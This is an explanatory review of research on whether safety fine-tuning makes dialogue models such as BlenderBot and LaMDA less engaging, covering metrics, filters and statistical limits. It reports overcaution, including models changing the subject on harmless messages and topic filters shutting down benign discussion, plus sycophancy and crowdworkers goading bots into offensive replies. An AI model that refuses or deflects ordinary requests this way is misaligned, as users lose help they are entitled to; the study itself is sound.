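# Safety fine-tuning and conversational quality in dialogue models

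## Dialogue models, safety training and how conversation is scored

A dialogue model is a language model that takes the messages in a conversation so far and produces the next one. Before release, developers usually train such a model further to make harmful, offensive or dangerous replies rarer, a step called safety fine-tuning. Since about 2020, researchers have been testing whether this step also makes the model evasive, dull or unnatural to talk to. Their answers depend heavily on what they counted as good conversation and which two models they compared.

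### From text prediction to conversation

A dialogue model is first trained on a very large body of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). It learns to predict each token from the ones before it, and the result is called a pre-trained model. This model can carry on a conversation because its training text contains conversations, but it also imitates the insults and errors in them. Facebook's AI laboratory pre-trained BlenderBot, a chatbot it released in 2020, on 1.5 billion Reddit comments (Roller, Dinan and colleagues, 2020, *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*).

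After pre-training, developers fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples or ratings. For BlenderBot, the examples were conversations that crowdworkers (people paid per task online) had written to show personality, empathy and knowledge. Post-training is a wider term for everything developers do after pre-training to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Much of it today is preference training, in which people choose between replies and developers train the model towards the chosen ones. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

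Developers can try to make a dialogue model safer by deleting offensive text before pre-training or by fine-tuning on examples that pair an unsafe message with a safe reply. They can also leave the weights unchanged and add a classifier, a second model that labels messages safe or unsafe. When the classifier flags a message, the system sends a stock apology or changes the subject. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) tried all of these methods on models of the BlenderBot design in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*.

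In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned Google's LaMDA model to rate its own candidate replies. The system then dropped candidates below a safety threshold and sent the best of the rest. To improve factual accuracy, they separately trained the model to query a search system, a calculator and a translator and to revise its draft from the results. Among replies that make claims about the outside world, they measured the share whose claims a known source supports, which they called groundedness. A grounded reply can still be false if the source is wrong.

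### Why a trade-off seemed likely

Xu and colleagues described a conflict between making a dialogue model safe and making it engaging. A model that always replies "I don't know how to respond" is inoffensive but far from engaging, while one that will discuss any topic is much more likely to say something offensive. They did not think the conflict was inevitable, and looked for a model that was both safe and engaging. Researchers now use the term "alignment tax" for any ability or quality that a model loses through training for safety or helpfulness.

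A toy program called GenericBot shows how easily such a loss could go unnoticed. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues built it while developing Google's chatbot Meena, and describe it in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020). GenericBot answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Crowdworkers still judged 70% of its replies sensible, against 62% for DialoGPT, Microsoft's neural chatbot. If safety training made a lively model reply like GenericBot, a researcher who measured only sensibleness might report an improvement.

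A model may also say "I don't know" for different reasons. Declining a harmless request because it looks harmful is a false refusal, while declining for lack of knowledge is abstention, which the model's developers may have wanted.

### Automatic scores

Perplexity is the cheapest measure, since it needs no human raters. The researcher takes a real human reply and computes how much probability the model gave to each of its tokens in turn. For a reply of *m* tokens,

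$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log p(w_i \mid \text{conversation so far},\, w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

Suppose the human reply is "I like the sea", and the model gave its four tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/16. Their product is 1/256. The fourth root of 256 is 4, so the perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better, and the minimum is 1.

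Adiwardana and colleagues found that, across versions of Meena, perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation in their main human-rated quality score when people chatted freely with the model. The relationship was much weaker for BlenderBot. The version with 9.4 billion parameters (adjustable weights) had a perplexity of 12.2 on Reddit text, compared with 13.3 for the version with 2.7 billion. Yet raters who compared the two directly found the smaller one more engaging 56% of the time.

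Perplexity measures how well a model predicts human text, but users see text that the model generates. That text also depends on decoding, the procedure that turns token probabilities into a reply. When Roller and colleagues forced BlenderBot's replies to be at least 20 tokens long without changing its weights, raters preferred the longer version in 83% of comparisons, although the perplexity was identical. A model that has learned through safety training not to return an insult will also predict rude human replies less well, so its perplexity on such text can rise even if its conversation is no worse. Perplexities are also comparable only between models that split text into the same tokens.

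Word overlap, or F1, does score the generated reply, by comparing it with what a human said at the same point. Precision is the fraction of the model's words that appear in the human reply. Recall is the fraction of the human's words that appear in the model's. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If the human said "I love the beach" and the model generated "I love swimming", precision is 2/3, recall is 2/4 and F1 is about 0.57. Generating "I hate the beach" would give an F1 of 0.75.

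*The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* (Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues, 2019) reports that a program which always replied "i am you to do and your is like" would have beaten all 23 entrants in a 2018 chatbot competition on F1, a measure of word overlap. It scored 19.6 out of 100, and the best entrant scored 19.5. The entrant that led on every automatic measure came second when people judged the chatbots. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (2016) had already compared word-overlap scores with human judgement and found a small positive correlation on Twitter chat and none on technical support conversations. Whether F1 falls or holds steady after safety training is therefore poor evidence of whether conversation got worse.

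### Ratings of single replies

To evaluate Meena, Adiwardana and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether each reply made sense in context and, if so, whether it was specific to that context. If someone says "I love tennis", the reply "That's nice" is sensible but would fit dozens of other conversations, while a reply that mentions Roger Federer is specific. Replies that didn't make sense were automatically counted as not specific. The sensibleness and specificity average (SSA) is the average of the percentage of replies judged sensible and the percentage judged specific. GenericBot scores higher than DialoGPT on sensibleness alone, but none of its replies were specific, so its SSA is 35%, compared with 51% for DialoGPT.

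The team collected ratings in two ways. In the static version, each model replied to the same 1,477 snippets of conversation, one to three turns long, and five crowdworkers rated each reply. In the interactive version, people chatted with the model about anything they liked for 14 to 28 turns and rated its replies as they went. Humans talking to humans scored 97% on sensibleness and 75% on specificity in the interactive version, so even people give generic replies fairly often. In the static version, raters agreed 76% of the time on sensibleness and 66% on specificity.

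SSA leaves out empathy and humour, as the Meena team acknowledged. XiaoIce, a Chinese chatbot designed for long-term engagement, scored only 31%, although the volunteers who talked to it noticed empathy and a fun personality. (The test conditions also put XiaoIce at some disadvantage.)

Thoppilan and colleagues found another gap as models improved. A model could answer a question about how to throw a ball by saying that you pick it up and then throw it, which is sensible and specific but not useful. For LaMDA, they added a third question, which was whether a reply is interesting. An interesting reply is likely to catch someone's attention or arouse their curiosity, or is unexpected, witty or insightful. A reply gets each label if at least three of five raters say it applies, and only specific replies can count as interesting. SSI is the average of the percentages of replies labelled sensible,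 specific and interesting. If 90% of a model's replies are sensible, 60% specific and 20% interesting, its SSI is about 57%.

SSI is the average of sensibleness, specificity and interestingness, so a model that gained ten points of sensibleness and lost ten of interestingness would have the same SSI as before. One might fear roughly this change from safety training, so the three components matter more than the average. The LaMDA team rated SSI on the static Meena snippets, so it also doesn't measure whether a model repeats itself over a long chat.

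### Choosing between whole conversations

*ACUTE-EVAL* (Li, Weston and Roller, 2019) proposed a method for comparing whole conversations. The researcher collects chats between people and model A, and between people and model B. A rater then sees one chat of each kind side by side, with the models' messages highlighted, and answers one question. For engagingness, meaning how much people want to go on talking to a model, the question is "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" Of three phrasings tried, this one produced the most agreement, 87.5%, though the trial used a single hand-picked pair of chats and about 20 raters per question. Another question is which speaker sounds more human.

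A's win rate is the share of comparisons in which raters prefer A, so 60 out of 100 gives a win rate of 60%. A binomial test then gives the probability of a result at least that lopsided if each choice were equally likely to go either way. For 60 out of 100, that probability is about 5.7%, slightly above the usual 5% threshold for significance. For 120 out of 200, the same win rate, it is about 0.6%.

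This arithmetic matters for safety research because researchers often hope for a tie. Xu and colleagues used this method to check whether their safer model was equally engaging. But a finding of no significant difference is weaker than a finding of equality. If raters truly preferred the untreated model 55% of the time, an experiment with 100 comparisons would detect that preference only about one time in seven.

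A win rate is also relative, so two tedious models can split the votes evenly. To save money, researchers sometimes have each model talk to itself and show raters those chats instead of chats with people. This usually gives a similar ranking, but one model that Li and colleagues tested beat three of its six rivals in chats with people and lost to all six in self-chat, where it fell into loops.

Short chats also make models look better than they are. BlenderBot's 2.7-billion-parameter version won 49% of comparisons with human conversationalists, but Roller and colleagues warned readers not to take this at face value. The phrase "do you have" appeared 110 times in 100 of its chats, against 6 times in the same amount of human conversation, and a reader of one 14-turn chat would not notice the repetition. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022)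 compared five methods of human evaluation and found that the best one depended on which models were being compared.

### Qualities that come apart

Fluency, engagingness, helpfulness and user preference are easy to confuse. Fluency is whether the text reads as natural, well-formed language. Engagingness is whether it makes the user want to keep talking. Helpfulness is whether the user gets what they need; for LaMDA, a helpful reply had to contain information that the user had checked independently and found both correct and useful. User preference is which reply or conversation a person picks, for whatever reason. They may pick a reply for a bad reason, such as sycophancy, where the model agrees with or flatters the user at the expense of accuracy. This is a problem for preference training because its reward models learn from these choices.

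These qualities can move in opposite directions. For *What makes a good conversation?* (2019), crowdworkers chatted with 28 configurations of a chatbot and rated each on eight aspects. Pushing the model towards rarer words made it more engaging but less fluent, and its replies made less sense. The best configurations came close to human scores for engagingness but fell well short on humanness. BlenderBot showed a similar split when compared with Meena. A version trained to avoid overused phrases beat Meena on humanness 70% of the time, compared with 65% for the standard version, but on engagingness it won only 64% of the time, compared with 75%. Anyone who claims that safety training "hurts conversation" therefore needs to specify which quality they mean.

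### Three ways to compare models

One design compares the same model before and after fine-tuning. The architecture and pre-training text stay fixed, so if the decoding does too, any difference comes from the fine-tuning. Whether safety training caused it depends on what else the fine-tuning included. LaMDA's fine-tuning covered quality, safety and the use of search, so a before-and-after comparison measures their combined effect.

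The measured effect of a safety or factuality step depends on the baseline, which is the model without that step, whatever other training it has had. If the baseline is a raw pre-trained model, almost any fine-tuning on good conversation will make it more pleasant to talk to, and that gain can hide a real loss of conversational quality caused by the safety step. A baseline already tuned for conversation gives a much fairer test.

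Another design compares the same model with and without a filter. Because the weights stay the same, this is the cleanest way to measure how the filter affects conversational quality, but it does not show what retraining the model would do. The result also depends on how often the filter acts and what it sends in place of a blocked reply. In friendly small talk, a filter may hardly ever act, leaving raters to compare two nearly identical sets of chats. The two versions must also differ only in the filter. Meena's SSA rose from 72% to 79% between its basic and full versions, but the full version had new decoding settings, a rule against repetition and a safety classifier, so the increase is little evidence of the classifier's effect.

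The remaining design compares two different released models. It can show which one people prefer to talk to, but very little about why. BlenderBot beat Meena 75% to 25% on engagingness, but the two differed in training data, fine-tuning and reply length. Meena's chats also came from Google employees who knew they were talking to it, and Google had withheld some toxic chats. When Roller and colleagues removed BlenderBot's minimum reply length and changed nothing else, the two models tied at 50% each.

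## BlenderBot with and without safety measures, 2020 to 2022

Xu and colleagues built a dozen safer versions of BlenderBot's 2.7-billion-parameter model and tested whether people found them as engaging as the original. The original is a fair baseline because Facebook had already fine-tuned it on friendly conversation.

### Filters, baked-in safety and cleaner data

The simplest measure was a two-stage model, in which a classifier checks both the user's message and BlenderBot's draft reply. If it flags either one, the system sends a non sequitur, which asks whether the user wants to talk about something else and proposes a random topic from a list of 1,087 safe ones. In one test dialogue, a user said they made fun of old people because old people are gross. The baseline model agreed, while the filtered version suggested talking about Gary Numan, the British musician.

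A filter requires running a second model, and anyone who downloads the chatbot can remove the filter. Xu and colleagues therefore also tried to "bake in" safety during training. Each training example pairs a conversation with the reply that the model should learn to give. Wherever the classifier flagged the last message or the reply, they replaced the reply with a non sequitur. The model then learns to change the subject and needs no classifier after training. A weight controls how often training draws on the altered examples. One version was trained this way only in fine-tuning, and another from the start of pre-training. The team also baked in a canned apology, in which the model says that it isn't sure what to say and thanks the user for sharing.

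Another option was to delete offensive text before pre-training. The team tried removing every exchange that the classifier flagged, which left 70% of the Reddit data. They also tried removing all posts by any author with more than 12% of posts flagged, which left 30%. They expected a model trained on the filtered data to handle insults poorly, because it wouldn't have learned how to respond to them and these models often copy what the user has just said.

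Some simpler measures did little for safety. A classifier flagged 10.0% of the model's replies to Reddit messages, and banning a list of offensive words during decoding only lowered this to 9.1% or 7.9%, depending on the list. The model could still write an offensive reply using inoffensive words. Training the model to use fewer gendered words raised its perplexity from 8.8 to 9.7, but raters who compared it with the baseline for engagingness split 50 to 50.

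### Provoking the model on purpose

To train a better classifier, Xu and colleagues paid crowdworkers to chat with bots and goad them into offensive replies. Many workers began by swearing, which existing classifiers catch easily. The team then revised the instructions to suggest open questions about sensitive topics, and the bots gave more offensive replies. The team collected 5,784 dialogues containing about 79,000 messages. Raters judged about 40% of the messages offensive, and the bots wrote a third of those.

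The team set aside 180 adversarial dialogues for testing. Each model wrote the next reply in every dialogue, and three people judged whether it was acceptable. Because only this final reply was scored, the test measures how a model reacts to a provocation but doesn't show how the conversation would have continued.

To measure engagingness, people had ordinary, friendly chats with each model. Raters then used ACUTE-Eval to compare each safer version with the baseline. The table gives the main results, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the baseline.

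| Version of BlenderBot | Acceptable replies to provocation | Win rate against baseline | Non sequiturs in friendly chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 55.0% | – | – |
| Filter: general safety classifier | 87.2% | 45% | 2.6% |
| Filter: classifier trained on adversarial dialogues | 94.4% | 47% | 0.3% |
| Filter: sensitive-topic classifier | 73.3% | 37%* | 8.0% |
| Filter: general safety and topic classifiers | 92.2% | 50% | 8.0% |
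| Filter: adversarial and topic classifiers | 96.6% | 51% | 4.8% |
| Baked-in non sequiturs, fine-tuning only | 75.6% | 46% | 0.0% |
| Baked-in non sequiturs, from pre-training | 68.3% | 45% | 0.0% |
| Baked-in canned apology | not reported | 40%* | not reported |

Filtering with the best single classifier raised the share of acceptable replies from 55.0% to 94.4%. Raters preferred the filtered model 47% of the time and the baseline 53%, which is not a significant difference. Fine-tuning with non sequiturs raised the acceptable share only to 75.6%. Raters preferred that model 46% of the time and the baseline 54%, which is also not a significant difference. Xu and colleagues concluded that a model can be both safe and engaging.

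The 94.4% probably overstates how well that filter would work in use. Its classifier had learned from the same kind of dialogues it was tested on. The test provocations also came from people attacking six other versions of BlenderBot, so nobody was looking for this filter's weaknesses. Crowdworkers got better at provoking a bot the longer they talked to it, and real users could too. Some fairly plain provocations also got through. When asked for its least favourite country, the filtered model replied that it lived in the U.S. and hated it there.

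Which approach works better depends on the kind of provocation. *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2021), the conference version of the same work, added a test with 180 toxic comments from Wikipedia, written by people who were not trying to trick a chatbot. The baseline gave acceptable replies to 67.8% of them. Filtered models scored about 98%, and models with baked-in non sequiturs scored between 99.4% and 100%. Baked-in safety therefore worked very well against open abuse but was much weaker against subtle goading.

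### What the raters actually compared

In friendly chat, the best single classifier triggered a non sequitur in only 0.3% of replies (last column of the table), or about one chat in 50 if the model replies seven times per chat. The engagingness results therefore come almost entirely from raters comparing two sets of conversations in which the filter had done nothing.

The tie therefore supports only the conclusion that people don't mind a filter that hardly ever acts. Nobody measured how engaging the filtered model was when a user wanted to discuss racism or a violent film, where the filter might act often. The baked-in result is more informative because fine-tuning changed the model's weights. That could have made every reply worse, including those that raised no safety problem, but raters did not find a clear loss.

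The choice of rating method may also have made a loss harder to detect. Smith and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the BlenderBot experiments, later found that comparing whole conversations works best for faults that emerge gradually, such as repetition. Comparing two models reply by reply tends to work better when they clearly differ in how well their replies fit the preceding messages, for example when one changes the subject abruptly.

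### The topic filter and the canned apology

Two versions did lose significantly. The first, which lost 37 to 63, used a sensitive-topic classifier to steer the model away from politics, religion, drugs, medical advice, and sex and relationships. Xu and colleagues suggested that this classifier interrupted too often, since it changed the subject about three times as often as the general safety classifier.

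Xu and colleagues' own data count against this explanation. When they combined the topic classifier with the general safety classifier, the system changed the subject in 8.0% of replies, the same rate as with the topic classifier alone. Yet raters split 50 to 50 between this version and the baseline. With an older safety classifier, the system changed the subject in 4.9% of replies, and raters preferred it to the baseline 55 to 45. The researchers acknowledged not knowing why the combined filter did better.

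Part of the explanation may be that different people chatted with each version. In the same conversations, a system with a second classifier should interrupt at least as often as it did with one. But the topic and adversarial classifiers together interrupted in only 4.8% of replies, compared with 8.0% for the topic classifier alone. The conversations must have differed, presumably because some people raised more sensitive subjects than others. Raters saw pairs drawn from a limited set of chats, so the same few dull chats could have lowered a version's score repeatedly. The topic filter may well have annoyed people, but a single comparison is weak evidence that it did.

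The canned apology lost its comparison, 40% to 60%. Xu and colleagues concluded that non sequiturs are more engaging than bland apologies because a new topic can start an interesting conversation. This is plausible, but the ratings don't show it, because the fine-tuned model with baked-in non sequiturs produced none in the friendly chats that raters read. The appeal of new topics therefore can't explain its score of 46%.

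The researchers also never compared the apologising model directly with the one that changes the subject. The two models' scores against the baseline differ by only six points, which would fall just short of significance even with 500 ratings for each. The apologising model might simply have apologised too often. In the friendly conversations used for automatic scoring, it gave its canned reply 1.2% of the time, compared with 0.2% for the model that changes the subject. How often it did so in the chats that people rated is unknown.

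### What "not significant" can rule out

Neither version of the paper gives the number of ratings behind each comparison, but if it was similar across comparisons, it was probably between 100 and 500. Xu and colleagues marked results like a 60 to 40 split as significant and results like a 55 to 45 split as not significant. Under a two-sided binomial test at the 5% threshold, the 60 to 40 split would be significant only with about 100 ratings or more, and the 55 to 45 split would fall short only with fewer than about 500.

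With 100 ratings, a win rate of 47% is compatible with a true rate from about 37% to 57%, so the experiment could not rule out a loss as large as the topic filter's. With 500 ratings, the range narrows to about 43% to 51%, which rules out a large loss but not a moderate one.

All three models fine-tuned with baked-in non sequiturs won slightly less than half of their comparisons. The two in the table won 45% and 46%, and a third, which the team fine-tuned using a different classifier, won 49%. Chance could easily produce this, and so could a small real loss. The filters show no such pattern, with win rates that average almost exactly 50%, excluding the topic classifier used on its own.

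### When changing the subject becomes a habit

Conversational quality dropped most clearly in a smaller model. Pre-training takes a lot of compute, so Xu and colleagues used 400-million-parameter models to compare the training methods. For the baked-in version, they replaced the replies in half of the flagged Reddit examples with non sequiturs and discarded the other half.

The resulting pre-trained model changed the subject far too often. Its F1 on friendly conversation was 0.072, compared with 0.153 for the model trained on the full Reddit data, while perplexity rose only slightly, from 17.3 to 18.2. F1 measures word overlap, which is usually weak evidence about quality, but here the researchers could see the cause of the drop in the replies. Deleting offensive text instead harmed neither measure. F1 was 0.154 after they removed flagged exchanges and 0.157 after they removed offensive authors.

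Fine-tuning on the crowdworkers' conversations raised the baked-in model's F1 to 0.187 but undid most of the safety training. The share of its replies to Reddit messages that a classifier flagged rose from 0.05% before fine-tuning to 13.2% after. The team then mixed non sequiturs into the fine-tuning data as well. With enough of them, the flagged share fell to 0.2% and F1 was 0.186, about the same as the 0.184 and 0.185 that the models trained on cleaned data scored after fine-tuning. However, human raters did not compare these small models for engagingness, and the comparison includes no fine-tuned model without a safety step.

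The larger models also tended to change the subject. In reply to messages from Reddit, the fine-tuned 2.7-billion-parameter model produced a non sequitur 66.1% of the time, and the version with baked-in safety from pre-training did so 97.2% of the time. The classifier had flagged only about 30% of exchanges when the team cleaned the Reddit data, so many of these non sequiturs were probably replies to harmless messages.

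How often the fine-tuned model changed the subject depended partly on the weight the researchers chose for altered examples. At a weight of 0.5, the model changed the subject in 29.3% of its replies to Reddit messages, and a classifier flagged 3.3% of its replies as offensive. At 1.5, the setting the team chose for human evaluation, the figures were 66.1% and 0.9%. F1 hardly changed between the two settings because the researchers calculated it on friendly conversations, where the model almost never changed the subject. The human engagingness test had the same limitation, so neither measure would have shown a problem that might have made the model close to unusable for someone who talked to it the way people talk on Reddit.

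### Teaching the model to respond gracefully

Later researchers tried to train models to deal with awkward moments instead of avoiding them. In *SaFeRDialogues*, Ung, Xu and Boureau (2021) studied how a chatbot responds when a user objects to something offensive it has said. BlenderBot often defended itself or ignored the objection. Adding a filter made it less aggressive, but it could still ignore what the user said by changing the subject. In one example, a speaker praises the taste of Labrador meat, the other person says that this is scary, and the filtered model suggests talking about perfectionism.

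Ung and colleagues took offensive moments from the adversarial dialogues and asked crowdworkers to write objections to them. Other crowdworkers wrote polite replies that accepted the criticism, producing 7,881 dialogues. The team fine-tuned BlenderBot on an equal mix of these and ordinary conversation. Apologies rose from 19.2% to about 90% of its replies to criticism. This training changes how the model responds after it has offended someone, so it complements the measures of Xu and colleagues, which aim to prevent the offence.

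Raters who compared single replies to an objection found the retrained model significantly more engaging than the filtered one, by 65 to 35. They also preferred it to the unfiltered baseline, by 61 to 39, but this difference was not significant. The filter was responding to offensive material in this test, which it rarely did in the friendly chats of Xu and colleagues. The result suggests that changing the subject is much less engaging than a fitting apology. It doesn't suggest that a filter is clearly worse than no filter, because the baseline, which often persisted in the offence, lost to the retrained model by a similar margin.

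The training does not seem to have harmed ordinary conversation. In 125 comparisons of whole friendly chats, raters preferred the retrained model to the baseline by 55% to 45%. The difference is not statistically significant, but the plausible range for the true win rate is about 46% to 64%, so a substantial loss is unlikely. When raters compared single replies in ordinary chat, they preferred the baseline by 56% to 44%, which is also not a significant difference.

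Ung and colleagues had to keep the model from apologising too often. BlenderBot's ordinary training chats came with short persona descriptions, but the new dialogues did not. When the researchers left the personas in, the model learned to associate a missing persona with apologising. A quarter of its replies in ordinary chat contained the word "sorry", and only 40% of those replies made sense. After the researchers removed the personas, the word appeared in 6.1% of ordinary replies, compared with 4.7% for the baseline.

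Some of the stiffness remained, with five sentences accounting for 85% of the model's replies to criticism. In one chat about voting history, the model mentioned that women could not vote until 1920. When the user called the restriction sexist, the model apologised as though the user had accused it. The apologies were also hollow, because the model promised to reflect on what it had said but did not learn from the conversation and could repeat the remark.

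Kim, Yu and colleagues (2022) argued in *ProsocialDialog* that stock replies disturb the flow of a conversation and that filters can shut down harmless discussion of gender or race, which may exclude the people most affected. But a model with no safety training can be too agreeable. When a user said that they had seen someone overdose and told nobody, BlenderBot and two other language models, GPT-3 and OPT, all condoned it.

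ProsocialDialog is a dataset of 58,137 conversations in which one speaker says something troubling and the other tries to change their mind. GPT-3 drafted the troubling messages, partly so that people wouldn't have to write them. Crowdworkers chose or wrote a relevant rule of thumb, such as a duty to look out for others, and based a constructive reply on it. Under guidelines that drew on research into persuasion, they were to ask questions before confronting the speaker, show empathy, and suggest a better course of action. Other workers checked the conversations for incoherent or harsh replies, and the team had 13.9% of them redone after the first check.

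Prost, a model trained on these conversations, gave more socially acceptable replies to problematic messages than the other language and dialogue models that Kim and colleagues tested. The finding shows that a model can learn to answer such messages directly. It covers only whether the replies are appropriate, not whether people would enjoy talking to Prost or tire of being corrected.

### A later claim that safety damaged quality

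Some later papers treat the harm to conversational quality as established. Khalatbari, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Flatness-Aware Gradient Descent for Safe Conversational AI*, write that earlier work found that reducing toxicity harms fluency, relevance, engagingness and diversity. They cite only a 2019 paper by Ghazarian and colleagues for this, and its title is about better automatic evaluation of dialogue systems and doesn't mention toxicity.

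The researchers' own experiments can't show whether safety training lowered BlenderBot's conversational quality, because the results don't include a version without safety training. They fine-tuned a 400-million-parameter BlenderBot with a new method and compared it with four other models that had also had some form of safety training.

The paper reports a "trade-off factor", which is meant to show how much fluency or diversity a model loses as its toxicity falls. Khalatbari and colleagues calculate it by rescaling a model's toxicity score and its fluency or diversity score, then taking a weighted average of the two. A model can therefore improve its trade-off factor by becoming less toxic, even if its fluency and diversity don't change. The paper's human ratings cover only toxicity.

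## LaMDA before and after fine-tuning, 2022

Xu and colleagues tested whether safety measures made an already pleasant chatbot worse to talk to. Thoppilan and colleagues at Google fine-tuned LaMDA for quality and safety together, then compared it with the pre-trained model. Safety and every quality score rose. But they reported no version trained for safety alone, so their results can't show how safety training affected conversation.

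### Rated dialogues

The largest LaMDA model has 137 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as the BlenderBot model in the safety experiments. Google also trained versions with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters. Half of LaMDA's pre-training text was dialogue from public forums, and the rest was mostly web pages, Wikipedia and programming sites.

To collect quality ratings, crowdworkers chatted with LaMDA about any topic in 6,400 dialogues of 14 to 30 turns. Other workers judged whether each of its replies was sensible, specific and interesting, the three components of SSI. Thoppilan and colleagues give the size of this dataset as 121,000 turns in their text and 61,000 in a table. The larger figure averages 19 turns per dialogue, which fits the required length, but the smaller averages fewer than 10. The smaller figure probably counts only LaMDA's replies, the only turns workers rated.

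To collect safety data, people held another 8,000 dialogues with LaMDA. Some chatted naturally, some raised sensitive topics and some tried to provoke unsafe replies. Three raters checked each of about 48,000 replies against a list of safety objectives. A reply counted as safe if, for every objective, at least two of the three found no violation. The objectives prohibited slurs and instructions for violence, but also medical and financial advice, gratuitous profanity and opinions likely to cause strong disagreement. About 86% of the replies counted as safe.

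### One model that writes and scores replies

The team used these ratings to teach LaMDA to score replies as well as write them. Each training example contained a conversation, a reply, the name of a quality such as "sensible" or "unsafe", and the rating. From these examples, the model learned to predict only the rating. After writing a reply, it could estimate how likely raters were to call the reply sensible or unsafe by processing just a few more tokens, whereas BlenderBot's filters needed a separate classifier.

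Once the safety threshold has ruled out some of LaMDA's candidate replies, the system ranks the rest by

$$\text{score} = 3\,P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting})$$

LaMDA then sends the candidate response with the highest score. The team gave sensibleness three times the weight of the other qualities because this worked well on all the team's measures.

Suppose a user mentions having just come back from Iceland, and LaMDA generates two candidates. One says "Welcome back, that sounds nice." The other asks whether the user saw Geysir, the hot spring that gave English the word "geyser". With some invented probabilities, the scores might be:

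| Candidate | P(sensible) | P(specific) | P(interesting) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Welcome back" | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 3.20 |
| Geysir question | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 3.85 |

The system would send the question about Geysir. If the question's probability of being sensible were only 0.60, its score would fall to 3.10 and the system would send the bland welcome instead. It would also send the welcome if the question failed the safety check, however interesting the question was. Discarding candidates cannot raise the best score, so the safety filter can only lower the predicted quality of LaMDA's reply or leave it unchanged. Any improvement has to come from the ranking or from better candidates.

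To get better candidate replies, the team had LaMDA score 2.5 million turns of dialogue from its pre-training data. They kept the 800,000 turns it rated as safe, sensible, specific and interesting, and fine-tuned the model to produce replies like these.

### Checking claims with a search system

The team fine-tuned the model again so that it would check factual claims before replying. To create the training data, crowdworkers read LaMDA's replies, looked up doubtful claims and rewrote the replies using what they found. They produced about 40,000 such turns, and judged whether the search queries or rewrites were correct in another 9,000.

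The resulting procedure starts with an ordinary draft reply. The model reads the conversation and the draft, then outputs either a search query or a final reply. The system runs any query through its search and other tools, and adds the results to the text the model reads next. The model can then send another query or reply to the user. The system limits the number of queries to prevent an endless loop.

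Thoppilan and colleagues illustrate this with a chat in which a researcher asked LaMDA what it thought of Rosalie Gascoigne's sculptures. LaMDA's draft praised them, said it preferred her later work and added that she had inspired Joan Miró. This was almost certainly false, because Miró was active from 1918 to the late 1960s and Gascoigne had her first solo exhibitions in the early 1970s. The model searched for the two names together and got a museum's description of Gascoigne's late start as an artist. It repeated the query and got the next result, which said she had practised Japanese flower arrangement before turning to sculpture. The final reply called her life inspiring, left out Miró and mentioned the flower arrangement, with a link to the source.

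The reply stayed enthusiastic and dropped an invented fact, but it also dropped the opinion about her later work. The search results neither supported nor contradicted the claim about Miró, so the same procedure might also remove a claim that is true but obscure.

Fine-tuning looks less beneficial in other published examples. When asked who wrote *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, the pre-trained model answered "Douglas Adams, one of the funniest people ever," while the fully fine-tuned LaMDA answered "Douglas Adams?"

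### Scores before and after

The table shows how human raters judged each version, in percent. The quality-and-safety version is the model before it learned to use the search system, and the team reported results for it only at the largest size. Informativeness is the share of all replies that contain claims supported by a known source, and groundedness is the same share among only the replies that make claims.

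| Version | Sensible | Specific | Interesting | Safe | Grounded | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained, 2B | 76.6 | 46.5 | 10.8 | 84.8 | 45.0 | 29.2 |
| Pre-trained, 8B | 79.1 | 46.5 | 11.3 | 87.5 | 47.1 | 29.5 |
| Pre-trained, 137B | 80.2 | 49.8 | 15.8 | 88.0 | 57.9 | 41.3 |
| Quality-and-safety tuned, 137B | 92.8 | 77.1 | 23.2 | 94.6 | 67.9 | 50.5 |
| Full LaMDA, 2B | 81.8 | 74.8 | 23.4 | 93.8 | 53.0 | 41.8 |
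| Full LaMDA, 8B | 88.0 | 77.4 | 22.2 | 93.5 | 64.6 | 50.2 |
| Full LaMDA, 137B | 92.3 | 79.0 | 25.7 | 95.2 | 73.2 | 62.3 |

Fine-tuning the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA for quality and safety raised its SSI (sensibleness, specificity and interestingness) score from 48.6 to 64.4 and cut the share of unsafe replies from 12.0% to 5.4%. Fine-tuning improved quality and safety more than a large increase in size did. The fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter model beat the pre-trained 137-billion-parameter model on all three SSI measures and on safety. The larger model was still ahead on groundedness, perhaps because it had memorised more facts.

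The search training had little effect on the quality scores. Sensibleness fell by half a point and interestingness rose by 2.5 points, and chance could explain either change in a test of 1,477 replies. When Adiwardana and colleagues ran the same test seven times on one version of Meena, the SSA scores had a standard deviation of 2 points. Because the comparison starts from a model already tuned for quality, it is fairly good evidence that teaching LaMDA to check its claims did not make its small talk noticeably worse.

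LaMDA made claims about the world more often after fine-tuning, so its gain in groundedness did not come from making fewer claims. The share of replies containing such claims, calculated by dividing informativeness by groundedness, rose from about 71% in the pre-trained model to 74% after quality and safety tuning and 85% after search training.

Groundedness had already risen by 10 points before the model learned to search, possibly because the quality and safety ratings also covered accuracy. Google told quality raters to mark factually wrong replies as not sensible, and misinformation counted as a safety violation. This overlap makes it even harder to separate the effects of the two kinds of training.

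### More specific, but not more interesting when specific

The share of LaMDA's replies rated interesting rose from 15.8% to 25.7% after fine-tuning. Raters could call a reply interesting only if they had also called it specific, and far more replies were specific by then, so the rise may not mean that LaMDA became livelier.

About 32% of the largest model's specific replies were also interesting before fine-tuning, compared with 30% after quality and safety tuning and 33% after search training. Its replies therefore became more interesting overall almost entirely because fewer of them were generic or senseless. In the smaller models, the share of specific replies that were interesting did rise, from 23% to 31% at 2 billion parameters and from 24% to 29% at 8 billion.

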